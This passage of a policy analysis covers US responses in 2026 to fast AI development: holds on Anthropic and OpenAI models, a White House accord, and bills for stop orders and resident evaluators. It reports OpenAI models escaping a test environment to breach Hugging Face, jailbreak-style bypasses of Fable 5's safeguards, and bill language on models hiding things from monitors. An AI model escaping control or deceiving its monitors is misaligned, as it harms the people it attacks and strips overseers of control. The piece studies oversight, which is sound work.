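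A law could limit companies' freedom to rewrite their thresholds by requiring them to notify the government before a change takes effect and to follow the old wording until an agency has reviewed the new one. SB 53 is weaker because it gives a developer 30 days to publish and explain a material change. A minimum threshold in the law would also stop companies from escaping the duty by deleting their own thresholds.

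Companies also decide for themselves whether they have crossed their thresholds, and that decision can be disputed even after a dramatic event. After the Hugging Face breach, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued that if the breach did not count as Critical, OpenAI had to explain how its threshold worked, as reported in Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026). Outside review partly addresses this problem. METR has shown that it can check Anthropic's reasoning, and the FRONTIER Act and the White House's accord with companies both involve outside auditors. But an auditor who checks only whether a company followed its policy will not object if the policy requires too little.

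The hardest problem to fix is that companies set different thresholds. If a company received resident evaluators when it crossed its own threshold, the same doubling of progress could bring them to Anthropic but leave OpenAI well below its Critical level. The company with the more cautious policy would bear the heavier burden, and other companies would learn to write looser policies. One of IFP's tests for any measure is whether it avoids this kind of disadvantage.

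In September 2026, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common measurements and incident reporting protocols, which would make developers' thresholds easier to compare. Until those exist, private thresholds are good enough to trigger a notice, because a false alarm creates little more than paperwork. But they are a poor basis for ordering a company to stop work, because companies with different thresholds would face different orders even if their AI development had sped up by the same amount.

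## The White House's case-by-case controls in 2026

In June 2026, the US government held back new models from two leading AI companies, sending Anthropic an export control order and asking OpenAI to limit a release. Congress had passed no law for that purpose. Later in the year, the government added a voluntary accord, a task force and a set of deadlines. The June measures were a response to fear of AI-assisted hacking, not to the automation of AI research, but they are the closest the US has come to a graded response.

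### The June executive order

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, traces the executive order to April, when Anthropic announced that its new model Mythos posed serious cyber risks. President Trump put off signing a version in May because he worried it would get "in the way" of the US lead over China, according to CBS News' *Trump signs AI executive order to give government early look*. The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before release, while some industry officials wanted 14. The version Trump signed on June 2 allows up to 30 days, as the lobbying firm BGR notes in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

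The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up two things:

- A classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
- A voluntary framework. Developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can choose those partners together with the government.

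Under Section 3(c), these provisions cannot be read to authorize mandatory licensing. But that limits only what officials can do under this section. Another clause preserves all of agencies' existing legal powers, so the order did not prevent the government from restricting Anthropic's models ten days later.

On August 3 the White House announced that the framework was finished, but would not disclose its contents or start date, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that companies at a White House meeting that week agreed to the framework, but the public and much of the industry still did not know which models it covered, what the thresholds were or who the trusted partners would be.

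### The two holds in June

| | Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A report that Amazon researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards | Concern about the model's capabilities, especially in hacking |
| Measure | No access for foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own staff | Release only to customers the government had cleared |
| Authority | An unpublished order, probably under a 2018 export control law | None cited; OpenAI called its agreement voluntary |
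| Duration | June 12 to 30, with partial relief on June 26 | June 26 to July 9 |
| What ended it | A new safeguard and promises to the government | Government clearance, under no published criteria |

Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for cyber defence. The government's order arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon without specific reasons, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for every customer.

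Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then raised concerns with the White House, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026).

Whether that finding justified the order is disputed. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. If so, the finding revealed little about any danger specific to Fable 5. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, and the government has published no analysis to compare with it. The government may also have had another motive. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports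 that US officials worried that Mythos had gone to partners too closely linked to China.

The legal basis is also uncertain. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* concludes that the Commerce Department most likely used the 2018 law, which lets it privately "inform" a company that it needs a licence for activities that may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. Commerce has often sent such letters about chip exports to China, but barring every foreign national, including those living in the US, from a commercial product was unprecedented.

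The hold ended in stages. On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 US institutions and to its own foreign staff. Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026) reported the next day that Fable 5 still needed approval from the Pentagon and the NSA, although other agencies had decided that it could safely return. Mythos 5 came back first despite having fewer safeguards, which makes sense only because the government had approved its users.

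On June 30, Commerce lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and it blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong, according to Anthropic. The company also promised the government earlier access to models, quick warnings about ways around its safeguards, and staff and compute for joint research. After the controls ended, it was still coordinating with officials over which other partners could use Mythos 5.

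OpenAI's hold began on the day Anthropic's eased. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that the company sent the government names of proposed customers and received feedback on them. OpenAI accepted this as a short-term step towards a wider release but did not want it to become the "long-term default". OpenAI said that its flagship version had not reached the company's own Critical level for cyberattacks and that, in tests on the Firefox and Chrome browsers, it found the beginnings of an exploit but did not produce a working one. By that account, the government restricted a model that OpenAI's policy did not require the company to halt.

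The delay may have done OpenAI little harm, since it had already planned two more weeks of security testing by people. The Commerce Department cleared the model for release on July 9, according to The News International's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 goes public Thursday after US standoff* (2026).

There may be more cases than these two. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes the administration as "regularly preventing" releases on unspecified criteria.

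### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On September 29, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with the White House that Trump called "morally binding". It contained four commitments without dates. Amazon, whose researchers had set off the first hold, did not sign.

Five days later Trump announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and its members include the vice president and the defence and Treasury secretaries. It must report within 120 days on AI's risks and opportunities and on the federal government's responsibilities, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026).

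The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on October 15, which started the 120-day period (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Counted from that day, the period ends on February 12, 2027. Members asked the President's science advisers for a report on three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". They did not discuss new laws or rules. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, took on building a system for companies to give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.

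On December 3, the six companies agreed to dates, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists from a White House statement:

- By December 31, 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timeline for technical safety controls.
- By January 31, 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

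The pledges are still voluntary, and there is no date by which the auditors must finish, so a company could meet every deadline before its auditor had examined any models. But both dates fall before the task force's time runs out on February 12, so it should at least know by then whether the companies kept these simple promises.

### Whether the measures cover automated AI research

The executive order does not mention automated AI research. Its threshold is based on hacking ability, so a model that was excellent at AI research but ordinary at hacking would not be covered. The 30-day review period is also tied to a planned release to partners, so it would never begin for a model that a company used only internally for research.

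None of the December commitments mentions AI that speeds up its own development either, although only weeks earlier METR had published its finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast. An external auditor could look into it if a company agreed. The science advisers could too, because the phrase "model control and accountability" is broad enough to cover it.

The government had suggestions to draw on. Hendrix describes a call, made two days before the Anthropic order, for mandatory third-party testing that would include automated research and development. ARI proposes that developers send the government confidential figures on research automation every quarter and report any material change within four business days. These reports would give a government the information it needs to notice an acceleration, and none of the White House's measures so far requires developers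 to provide that information.

AI Safety Newsletter's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* suggests that a government willing to block models that are good at hacking could also forbid companies to fully automate AI development. The government could try this with export controls, but they are poorly suited to it because they restrict access by nationality. The June order covered Anthropic's foreign employees, which could seriously disrupt a company with an international research staff, but as Anthropic described the order, American employees could still use the models. A company could comply fully with such an order while its American staff ran automated AI researchers in US data centres around the clock. If Commerce relied on the power that Just Security describes, it would also have to connect fast AI research to weapons of mass destruction.

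### Which rungs exist in practice

| Rung | What the White House had by December 2026 | What is missing for self-acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Enhanced monitoring | Voluntary early access to some models; an incident reporting system under construction | Regular figures on research automation |
| Compute reporting | No requirement in the order or the December deadlines | Any replacement for the reporting rule that Trump revoked in 2025 |
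| Resident evaluators | Temporary access for government testers; auditors that companies hire | Continuing government access to internal models |
| Stop orders | An export control order and a request to limit a release | A power aimed at domestic research use |
| Mandatory pause | No provision in the order or the December deadlines | A rule that applies to all covered developers |
| Convening other states | No provision in the order or the December deadlines | Matching limits abroad |

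The government started in the middle of its range of possible responses, with a binding order on June 12. It tried a milder request on June 26 and began work on general incident reporting only in October. It therefore used the strongest of these three measures first, when it knew least about what companies were doing.

No rule links one level of response to the next, either. If an auditor found that AI was doing nearly all of a company's research, nothing would require government evaluators to be brought in or officials to consider a stop order. The executive branch would have to decide again what to do and which law might allow it.

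### What happens if a company refuses

A company that ignored an export control order would break the law and could be prosecuted. Anthropic publicly disagreed with its order but complied the same day. OpenAI received only a request, and the June executive order contains no penalty for declining one. But OpenAI had just seen the government force a competitor's best models offline, so its choice was not fully voluntary.

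The government can also pressure companies in other ways. In February, before any of these holds, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the two sides failed to agree on how the military could use Claude. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites federal contracts, a share listing and the risk of another shutdown as reasons for Anthropic to cooperate.

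The December deadlines have no stated penalty. In October the task force's leaders warned companies that late notification and inadequate corrective action "will not be tolerated", but they didn't specify a consequence. If a company missed a deadline, officials could criticise it publicly, delay its next release or do nothing. They might have no existing power to act if a company refused a request to slow its internal research.

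### Speed, flexibility and the risk of favouritism

The main argument for the White House's approach is speed. The government restricted Fable 5 three days after its release, and Commerce Department spokesman Benno Kass defended the process to Semafor by noting that officials had addressed their concerns in two weeks. Few legislatures could have acted that quickly. Officials could also adjust the restrictions as they learned more, letting vetted institutions use Mythos 5 while Fable 5 stayed offline. Both companies complied with the restrictions.

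The government could act that quickly partly because it did not have to explain anything. A government that must publish its evidence moves more slowly, but is less likely to recall a product over a capability that much weaker models also have. Anthropic warned that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases. The record of compliance is less reassuring for self-acceleration. Anyone can see whether a public model is offline, but officials would find it much harder to confirm that a company had stopped using a model in its own research.

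Critics object mostly to the lack of rules. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called the result "a backdoor licensing regime", and Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, complained that this informal licensing lacked consistent rules and firm limits on state power. Roytburg and Nolan report the worry that, with no published criteria or appeal, officials could favour some companies and keep others out of the market. The same risk extends to customers, because the government has a say over which "trusted partners" get valuable early access to a powerful model.

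The June cases show why people suspect favouritism, though they do not prove it. Anthropic, which was already in a dispute with the Pentagon, received an order, while OpenAI received a request. One innocent explanation is that Fable 5 was already on the market and GPT-5.6 was not. Just Security argues that Commerce could end the speculation by publishing the nature of the threat, the steps that would resolve it and the likelihood that other companies' models had the same weakness.

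Foreign governments also had reason to object, because decisions in Washington cut off their access. By July, Secretary of State Marco Rubio was asking US diplomats to push back on talk of an American "kill switch", according to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

Even Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, if a statute makes the process transparent, fair and clear. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go further and turn the informal practice into licensing. Published criteria would matter even more for self-acceleration than for hacking. Anthropic could train a classifier against a known bypass in about two weeks, but a company accused of moving too fast would not know what to change unless the government told it what pace was acceptable.

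## Emergency stop orders in three US bills

Three US bills would replace the improvised holds of June 2026 with a written power to issue stop orders: the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) and the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), both in the House of Representatives, and a draft that Anthropic circulated in Congress. None had become law by early December. They differ a good deal in how easily an official could stop a dangerous model, but under all three, evidence that AI was speeding up its own development would not be enough on its own.

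### The July 2026 incident

In July, two OpenAI models got out of a testing environment, reached the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI called this an "unprecedented cyber incident", according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), an article on Rep. Ted Lieu's office website. The models acted without human direction, the Washington Examiner reported in *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*.

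Lieu, a California Democrat, and Rep. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the Kill Switch Act on July 23, days after OpenAI disclosed the attack. Lieu said the attack showed why safeguards had to be mandatory. But the bill's text is dated July 13, and Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) places the breakout in the week before the bill was introduced. The sponsors had probably started work before they heard about the incident, which then made the bill seem urgent.

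The incident also affected the debate over the FRONTIER Act, which Reps. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the same month. In August, Rep. Suhas Subramanyam pushed to add language on containing models to the bill and to have a committee take it up in September (Kelley 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

Anthropic's draft came later and has no sponsor. The company was showing it to lawmakers in confidence until Politico published it on October 16.

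### The three powers compared

| | FRONTIER Act (July text) | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who orders a halt | The Commerce Secretary | The Homeland Security Secretary | A federal court, if Commerce asks |
| Finding | An imminent catastrophic risk | A "covered incident" has already occurred | A foreseeable and imminent risk of catastrophe from a listed cause |
| Burden of proof | Commerce must show "adequate evidence" at a hearing | None stated | Commerce must persuade a judge who owes it no deference |
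| What an order can halt | Development, release and internal use | Running the model and access to it; no mention of training | Release or use |
| Duration | Up to 45 days, then 90, renewable | No expiry date | No time limit reported |
| Review | A hearing at Commerce, then a court | Reconsideration by the department, then a court | A court decides before any halt |

Trahan has since produced a revised version of the FRONTIER Act. Obernolte had not formally joined it by December 4, though the two were still talking. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the revision would still let the government block dangerous models and would still rely on independent evaluators, but would set no binding federal safety standards.

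The biggest reported change is that the revision does not override stronger state laws, so reports to California and New York would remain a second source of warnings. The July text would have stopped states from imposing their own requirements on AI developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting.

### What an official would have to find

Under the July FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary would have to find that a company's development, release or internal use of a model "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". A risk is catastrophic if the model could foreseeably contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model doing one of three things:

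- giving help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

Such a risk is imminent if it is "present or impending". The bill does not define "impending", so the Secretary would have some room to decide how many weeks or months away a danger could be and still count.

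Anthropic's draft uses the same two damage figures but lists fewer causes: a bioweapon, a cyberattack, and a model escaping its developer's control. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the thresholds mirror those in California's AI laws.

The Kill Switch Act does not ask officials to predict anything. The Homeland Security Secretary would consult the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence, then determine whether one of these events had already happened:

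- An AI system sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It did something unintended that killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It hid a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Only one of these requires harm. Homeland Security could therefore shut down a model for deceiving a monitor even if nobody was hurt, but it could not act on a forecast.

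Events during "red-teaming or other structured testing" do not count. This exemption is sensible, because companies would otherwise have less incentive to look for dangerous behaviour. But the attack on Hugging Face began in a test, so OpenAI's lawyers could have argued that the exemption applied. The more natural reading is that a test ends once the models are loose on the internet. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, but it does not define "other structured testing".

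The FRONTIER Act makes the smaller events reportable. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that three of the Act's four kinds of reportable incident require no harm: unauthorised access to a model's weights, loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. The essay adds that the government could still act only on large events. Commerce would hear about an escape like the one in July, but would have to show that a much worse incident was impending before it could halt the model.

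### From the first order to a judge

The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed procedure:

1. A warning reaches the Secretary. The largest developers would have to hire an evaluator with a government licence. An evaluator that finds an imminent catastrophic risk has 72 hours to refer it, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*.
2. The Secretary issues a provisional order on a preliminary determination. The company normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip that step if there is no time.
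3. The company has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days from the request to decide. Commerce has to hand over the information it relied on and show that adequate evidence supports the order.
4. The Secretary can then issue a final order with a written finding. It lasts 90 days, and each renewal requires a new finding on the facts at that time.
5. The company can now challenge the order in the federal district court in Washington. The judge can overturn it only if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful, a test that favours the government.

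The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. If both sides used all the time allowed for the hearing, the Secretary would have five days left to issue a final order. Until the final order, the courts could hear only constitutional claims, and the Secretary could pick the official who runs the hearing. So a company could lose the use of a model for six weeks before any judge looked at the evidence.

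In return, each order would have to identify the model, describe the practices that created the risk and state the conditions for lifting the order. The June order to Anthropic did not explain what the company had done wrong. The FRONTIER Act would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This rule may not have prevented the June order, since officials who cited another reason, such as foreign access, could argue that it did not apply.

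A Kill Switch order would be harder to escape. The company would have 48 hours to ask Homeland Security to reconsider, but the order would stay in force. If the department did not reply within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of its issue. The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions for lifting one, so a halt could continue indefinitely unless the department or a court ended it.

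The Kill Switch Act has stronger compliance checks. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records and confirm that it had carried out the order. Homeland Security would then have to verify this by audit, remote data, inspection or another forensic review. The penalty for defying an order could reach $20 million a day. Under the FRONTIER Act, the penalty could reach $10 million per violation per day, and wilful violations could also carry up to ten years in prison.

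Anthropic's draft would require Commerce to petition a federal court before stopping a model. Commerce would have to make its own case that the model was dangerous, separately from any evaluator's findings. The court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluator, according to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*.

### Whether an order could reach a company's own research

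The FRONTIER Act explicitly covers internal use and development, and an order under it could apply to a single purpose. For example, the Secretary could forbid a company from using a model for AI research but let customers use it for everything else. That distinction was not possible under the June export control order.

An order would normally extend to modified versions of the model and to later models trained in substantial part on its outputs, which would stop a company from passing the halted model's abilities to a successor. But the halted model might already have designed a better training method, and a successor built with that method could fall outside the order if the halted model produced none of its training data. The company could also move its research to other models not named in the order, much as happened at OpenAI after it restricted Astra in August.

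It is less clear whether the Kill Switch Act would cover a purely internal system. The bill applies to companies that make an AI system available to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it, if the system took more than $100 million of computing power to develop. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to such systems, but a company could argue that an unreleased research model is a different system. Lieu said in *AI kill switch bill needs to be passed this year* that the bill as written does not cover freely downloadable models.

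The bill contains one idea that would suit self-acceleration. Homeland Security would have to consider requiring companies to build in controls milder than a shutdown, such as limits on how fast a model runs or how much compute it gets. Less compute would slow an automated researcher without shutting it down. But the requirement would cover only the ability to apply these controls, and the department could order a company to use them only after a covered incident.

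### A company whose progress has tripled

Suppose a company tells the government that an AI system now does nearly all its research and that the company's progress has tripled. The system does what its developers ask, nobody outside the company uses it, and it has harmed no one.

To issue an emergency stop order under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary would have to describe an incident involving mass casualties or $1 billion in damage and explain why it was impending. A tripling in the pace of AI progress would not qualify, and neither would research without human oversight, because the bill's clause on unsupervised conduct covers only cyberattacks and serious crimes.

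The Secretary's best argument would be that, if few people still understand the research, the system could soon produce a successor that its developers cannot contain. The bill's wording allows this argument, since the feared incident need not involve the model that the company is using now. But the Secretary would be predicting the behaviour of a model that might not exist yet. Without evidence about that model, the risk would probably not count as "impending", and a court would be unlikely to uphold a final order.

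A provisional order might still go ahead, because it requires only a preliminary determination and no court could review its factual basis before a final order. A determined Secretary could therefore stop the system for up to 45 days on an argument that would fail later. In that time, working at triple speed, the company would have made as much progress as it used to make in about four and a half months. The Secretary could not repeat the order without materially different facts.

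Homeland Security could not act under the Kill Switch Act. The developer intended the AI to do AI research, so no covered incident has occurred.

Commerce would probably lose under Anthropic's draft too. A judge would find no bioweapon, escape or cyberattack, and might first have to decide whether progress had tripled. METR's estimates of Anthropic's acceleration varied widely with the method, and a judge who did not have to defer to experts would have to choose among estimates like these. Hashim says the draft includes ways to handle the risks of automated AI research, but automation is not among the reported grounds for a halt.

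One additional fact about a model could change these answers, even if the pace of research stayed the same:

| Added fact | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system hid some of its work from a monitor | Probably no halt without signs of an impending catastrophe | Halt possible, if the Act covers the system | Probably no halt |
| It designed a model that can help make a bioweapon, and release is days away | Halt likely | No halt before an incident | Halt possible, if the judge agrees |
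| It escaped and is attacking a power grid | Halt likely | Halt likely | Halt likely, once a judge has ruled |

A stop order is therefore a response to a dangerous model. Acceleration matters only as evidence that such a model may arrive sooner.

That limit is defensible. If officials could use an emergency power against speed alone, they would have to decide how fast is too fast, and an order against one company would leave its rivals free to continue. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that would also let Commerce issue emergency halts, handles the pace of development through separate powers.

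The difficulty is timing, which also worried Wasil and colleagues. If officials have to wait for evidence of a particular impending disaster, the company may have developed several newer models by then.

### The dispute over Anthropic's bar

Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act both use a test of $1 billion in damage or 50 casualties. Critics of Anthropic's draft often mention these figures, though many of them prefer the FRONTIER Act. The substantive disagreement is over who decides whether a model meets the test and what has to happen before the government can act.

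Hashim argues that the draft could make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. In June, Commerce took two models offline by sending a letter. Under the draft, Commerce would have to win in court to suspend a model, and no other agency or official could suspend one. State legislatures and courts also could not suspend a model on grounds of catastrophic risk.

Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objects that the judge must consider how a halt would harm the developer, its users and the public, but is not told to consider the harm of not ordering one. This may matter less than it seems, because a judge who accepted that a model might soon kill more than 50 people would already have that danger in mind. But the omission could decide a close case.

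The critics also doubt that good warnings would reach Commerce. Evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk, but they could certify themselves, and the developer could pay them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Commerce could not set standards for evaluators, or for what counts as a safe model, unless Congress passed another law.

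Anthropic has not fully defended the draft in public. Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and would change. He also suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints.

The best argument for a high bar is Anthropic's experience in June. A judge would have asked for the evidence before letting Commerce force Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. Court approval would also make it harder for officials to punish a company they disliked. Hashim accepts that this history explains the draft, and quotes Zvi's view that Anthropic worries more about rules being enforced against itself than about whether the government can enforce rules against everyone.

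The critics are right that the draft would make halting a model harder, which is the purpose of a standard checked by a court. But the FRONTIER Act addresses much of what went wrong in June with less delay. Commerce could act immediately, but would have to give reasons, justify the order at a hearing and let it lapse if the evidence did not hold up. That arrangement is better suited to a danger that could grow within days, especially when the company holds most of the evidence.

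The weak point is that an emergency stop order can stand for six weeks without review by a judge. In that time, a Commerce Secretary with a grudge against a company could use an order to hurt it and help a competitor. Congress could fix this by letting Commerce halt a model at once and requiring a court to confirm the order within a few days. Neither House bill included this step in July.

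## Resident evaluators and limits on capability growth

Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE AI Act is the first bill in the US Congress to deal directly with the pace of AI development. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline on November 19, 2026 and a discussion draft on December 2. Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act a day later, according to press releases republished by Targeted News Service. The current Congress ends in early January, so in practice both are bills for 2027.

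### When each bill would test a model

SAFE would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test each model before the company used it internally and before release. Models would have to meet the government's safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people or companies. Jacobs added in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that violations would bring civil penalties.

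MONITOR would set up a licensing system that requires companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Private "independent verification organisations", not government staff, would do the testing. The bill would write into law what the Center for American Progress describes as an existing practice of government approval for public releases.

The timing of the test matters most for self-acceleration. Suppose a company finishes training a model on March 1, gives it to its researchers on March 8 and plans to sell it from September 1. Under an approval rule, the government might not learn what the model can do until late August, after the researchers have used it for almost six months to help build its successor. Under SAFE, evaluators would test the model in the first week of March.

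A rule about releases would not apply to a model that a company never sold. Such a rule might encourage companies to keep their best models in-house longer, since internal use would need no approval. IFP warns that automated research could widen the gap between the models a company uses and those the public can get, which would concentrate power in the company.

### What evaluators could learn, and what they would need

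A company's report describes what the company chose to measure, and it appears after a delay. An evaluator working inside the company could also see the tests that went badly, the experiments that AI agents ran the night before, and whether staff read the code they approve. METR needed weeks of access to internal data and staff to conclude that Anthropic's August report had understated the company's acceleration.

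Requiring approval before release would reveal less about a company's research than resident evaluators would, but it would give the government more leverage, because a company that wants to sell a model has a strong reason to answer questions quickly. Resident evaluators would have similar leverage only if a refusal to cooperate could delay the company's next model.

To judge how far AI has taken over the research, evaluators would need at least:

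- the model itself before researchers start using it, including a version without safeguards, which can hide what it is able to do
- logs of real research by AI agents, because a test shows what a model can do but not how much the company relies on it
- records of how the company divides its compute
- private conversations with researchers
- a way to send findings to CAISI that the company cannot edit

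The last item would fix a problem with METR's assessment, which is that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the assessors found most informative. A government evaluator could pass such material to officials in confidence.

Access is of limited use without good tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law and finds that the blueprint's evaluations and audits rely on methods that do not yet exist. Resident evaluators would face the same problem, although they could at least develop new tests on the models that matter.

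### Evaluators who side with their hosts

An evaluator who spends two years in a company's offices will depend on its engineers to explain its systems, and may hope to work there one day. This can affect the evaluator's report even if nobody is corrupt. Judgments about self-acceleration are easy to influence because it is often hard to tell whether progress sped up because of AI or because the company bought more chips. The company will always have a plausible answer and will know more than the evaluator.

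Private verifiers face the same pressure, and more of it if the developer picks and pays them. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Schiff called for "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies and argued that only legislation could make every company accept them.

ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that the government must do this work first because no private market for it exists yet. Private firms could take over gradually, with government approval, if a healthy market developed. ARI also does not trust developers to set their own standards, noting that over two years each of the three leading companies walked back or worked around its own safety commitments.

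Rotating evaluators between companies would help, as would a waiting period before they could work for a former host. But the best protection is probably sending the raw data to a second team at CAISI that has never met the company's staff. That team could also compare companies to tell whether one's pace is unusual, which an evaluator who knows only one company cannot do.

### Which compute figures would reveal automation

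Compute reporting costs much less than resident evaluators, but the most obvious figures reveal little about automation. Consider an imaginary company that divides its compute like this:

| Use | January | December |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 50 units | 120 units |
| Large training runs | 20 | 40 |
| Experiments designed by people | 24 | 4 |
| Experiments designed by AI | 6 | 36 |
| Total | 100 | 200 |

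If the company reported only the total, officials would see that it had doubled its hardware. If it also reported how much went to customers, they would see a seemingly reassuring fall in the share for research and training, from 50% to 40%. Neither figure would show that, over the same year, AI went from designing a fifth of the experiments, measured by compute, to designing nine-tenths.

That last share is worth asking for, along with three other figures: how much work was done without human review, how often people reject the experiments that AI proposes, and how much compute the company now needs to match its best model of a year ago. Of these three, the first two help show whether people still make the decisions. The third shows whether the research is producing results, although it can't prove that AI was the reason.

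Total chips, electricity use, lines of code and the number of AI agents are poor substitutes, because all of them can rise when a company gains customers or when its agents produce a lot of unnecessary output. Hours of agent work are a somewhat better measure, but OpenAI's agents worked for many hours while doing very little of the high-level planning.

Even the best figure needs a careful definition of which experiments count as AI-designed. If a researcher tells a model to make training cheaper and it runs 400 experiments, the company could count all 400 as human-designed because a person gave the instruction. A stricter rule would count an experiment as AI-designed unless a person chose both its question and its method. Companies could get around this rule by having someone click "approve" on each experiment, so resident evaluators would have to check a sample of the logs.

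The closest thing in Congress to such a reporting rule is the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, from Democrat George Whitesides and Republican Pat Harrigan. According to *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from Whitesides' office, federal evaluators could request a company's own figures on AI-driven development, including estimates of the work done without human review and the methods behind those estimates. CAISI would also track how well AI systems can develop their successors. But the power to request figures is part of the government's testing agreements with companies, so it may not cover companies without one.

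Officials would also need a way to check the totals. IFP wants the Commerce Department to track sales of US chips, which would make it harder for a company to leave a data centre out of its report.

### What a cap on growth would allow

SAFE would let CAISI require companies to specify and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to AI development. Someone would have to express the limit on capability growth as a number. If companies chose their own numbers, CAISI would need the power to reject limits that were too loose. Otherwise, the cap would be no better than the thresholds companies already set for themselves.

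A capability that doubles every $T$ months grows by a factor of $2^{12/T}$ in a year. METR's measure of task length has doubled about every seven months, or grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year. A cap of one doubling every four months would allow growth by a factor of 8 a year. If the doubling time fell to two months, the yearly factor would be 64, well above the cap.

A cap like that would allow much faster progress than the seven-month trend. IFP similarly argues that "pacing" could prevent a jump as large as the one to Claude Mythos from happening every day, while still letting AI improve far faster than it does now.

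The trouble is that the answer changes with the measure:

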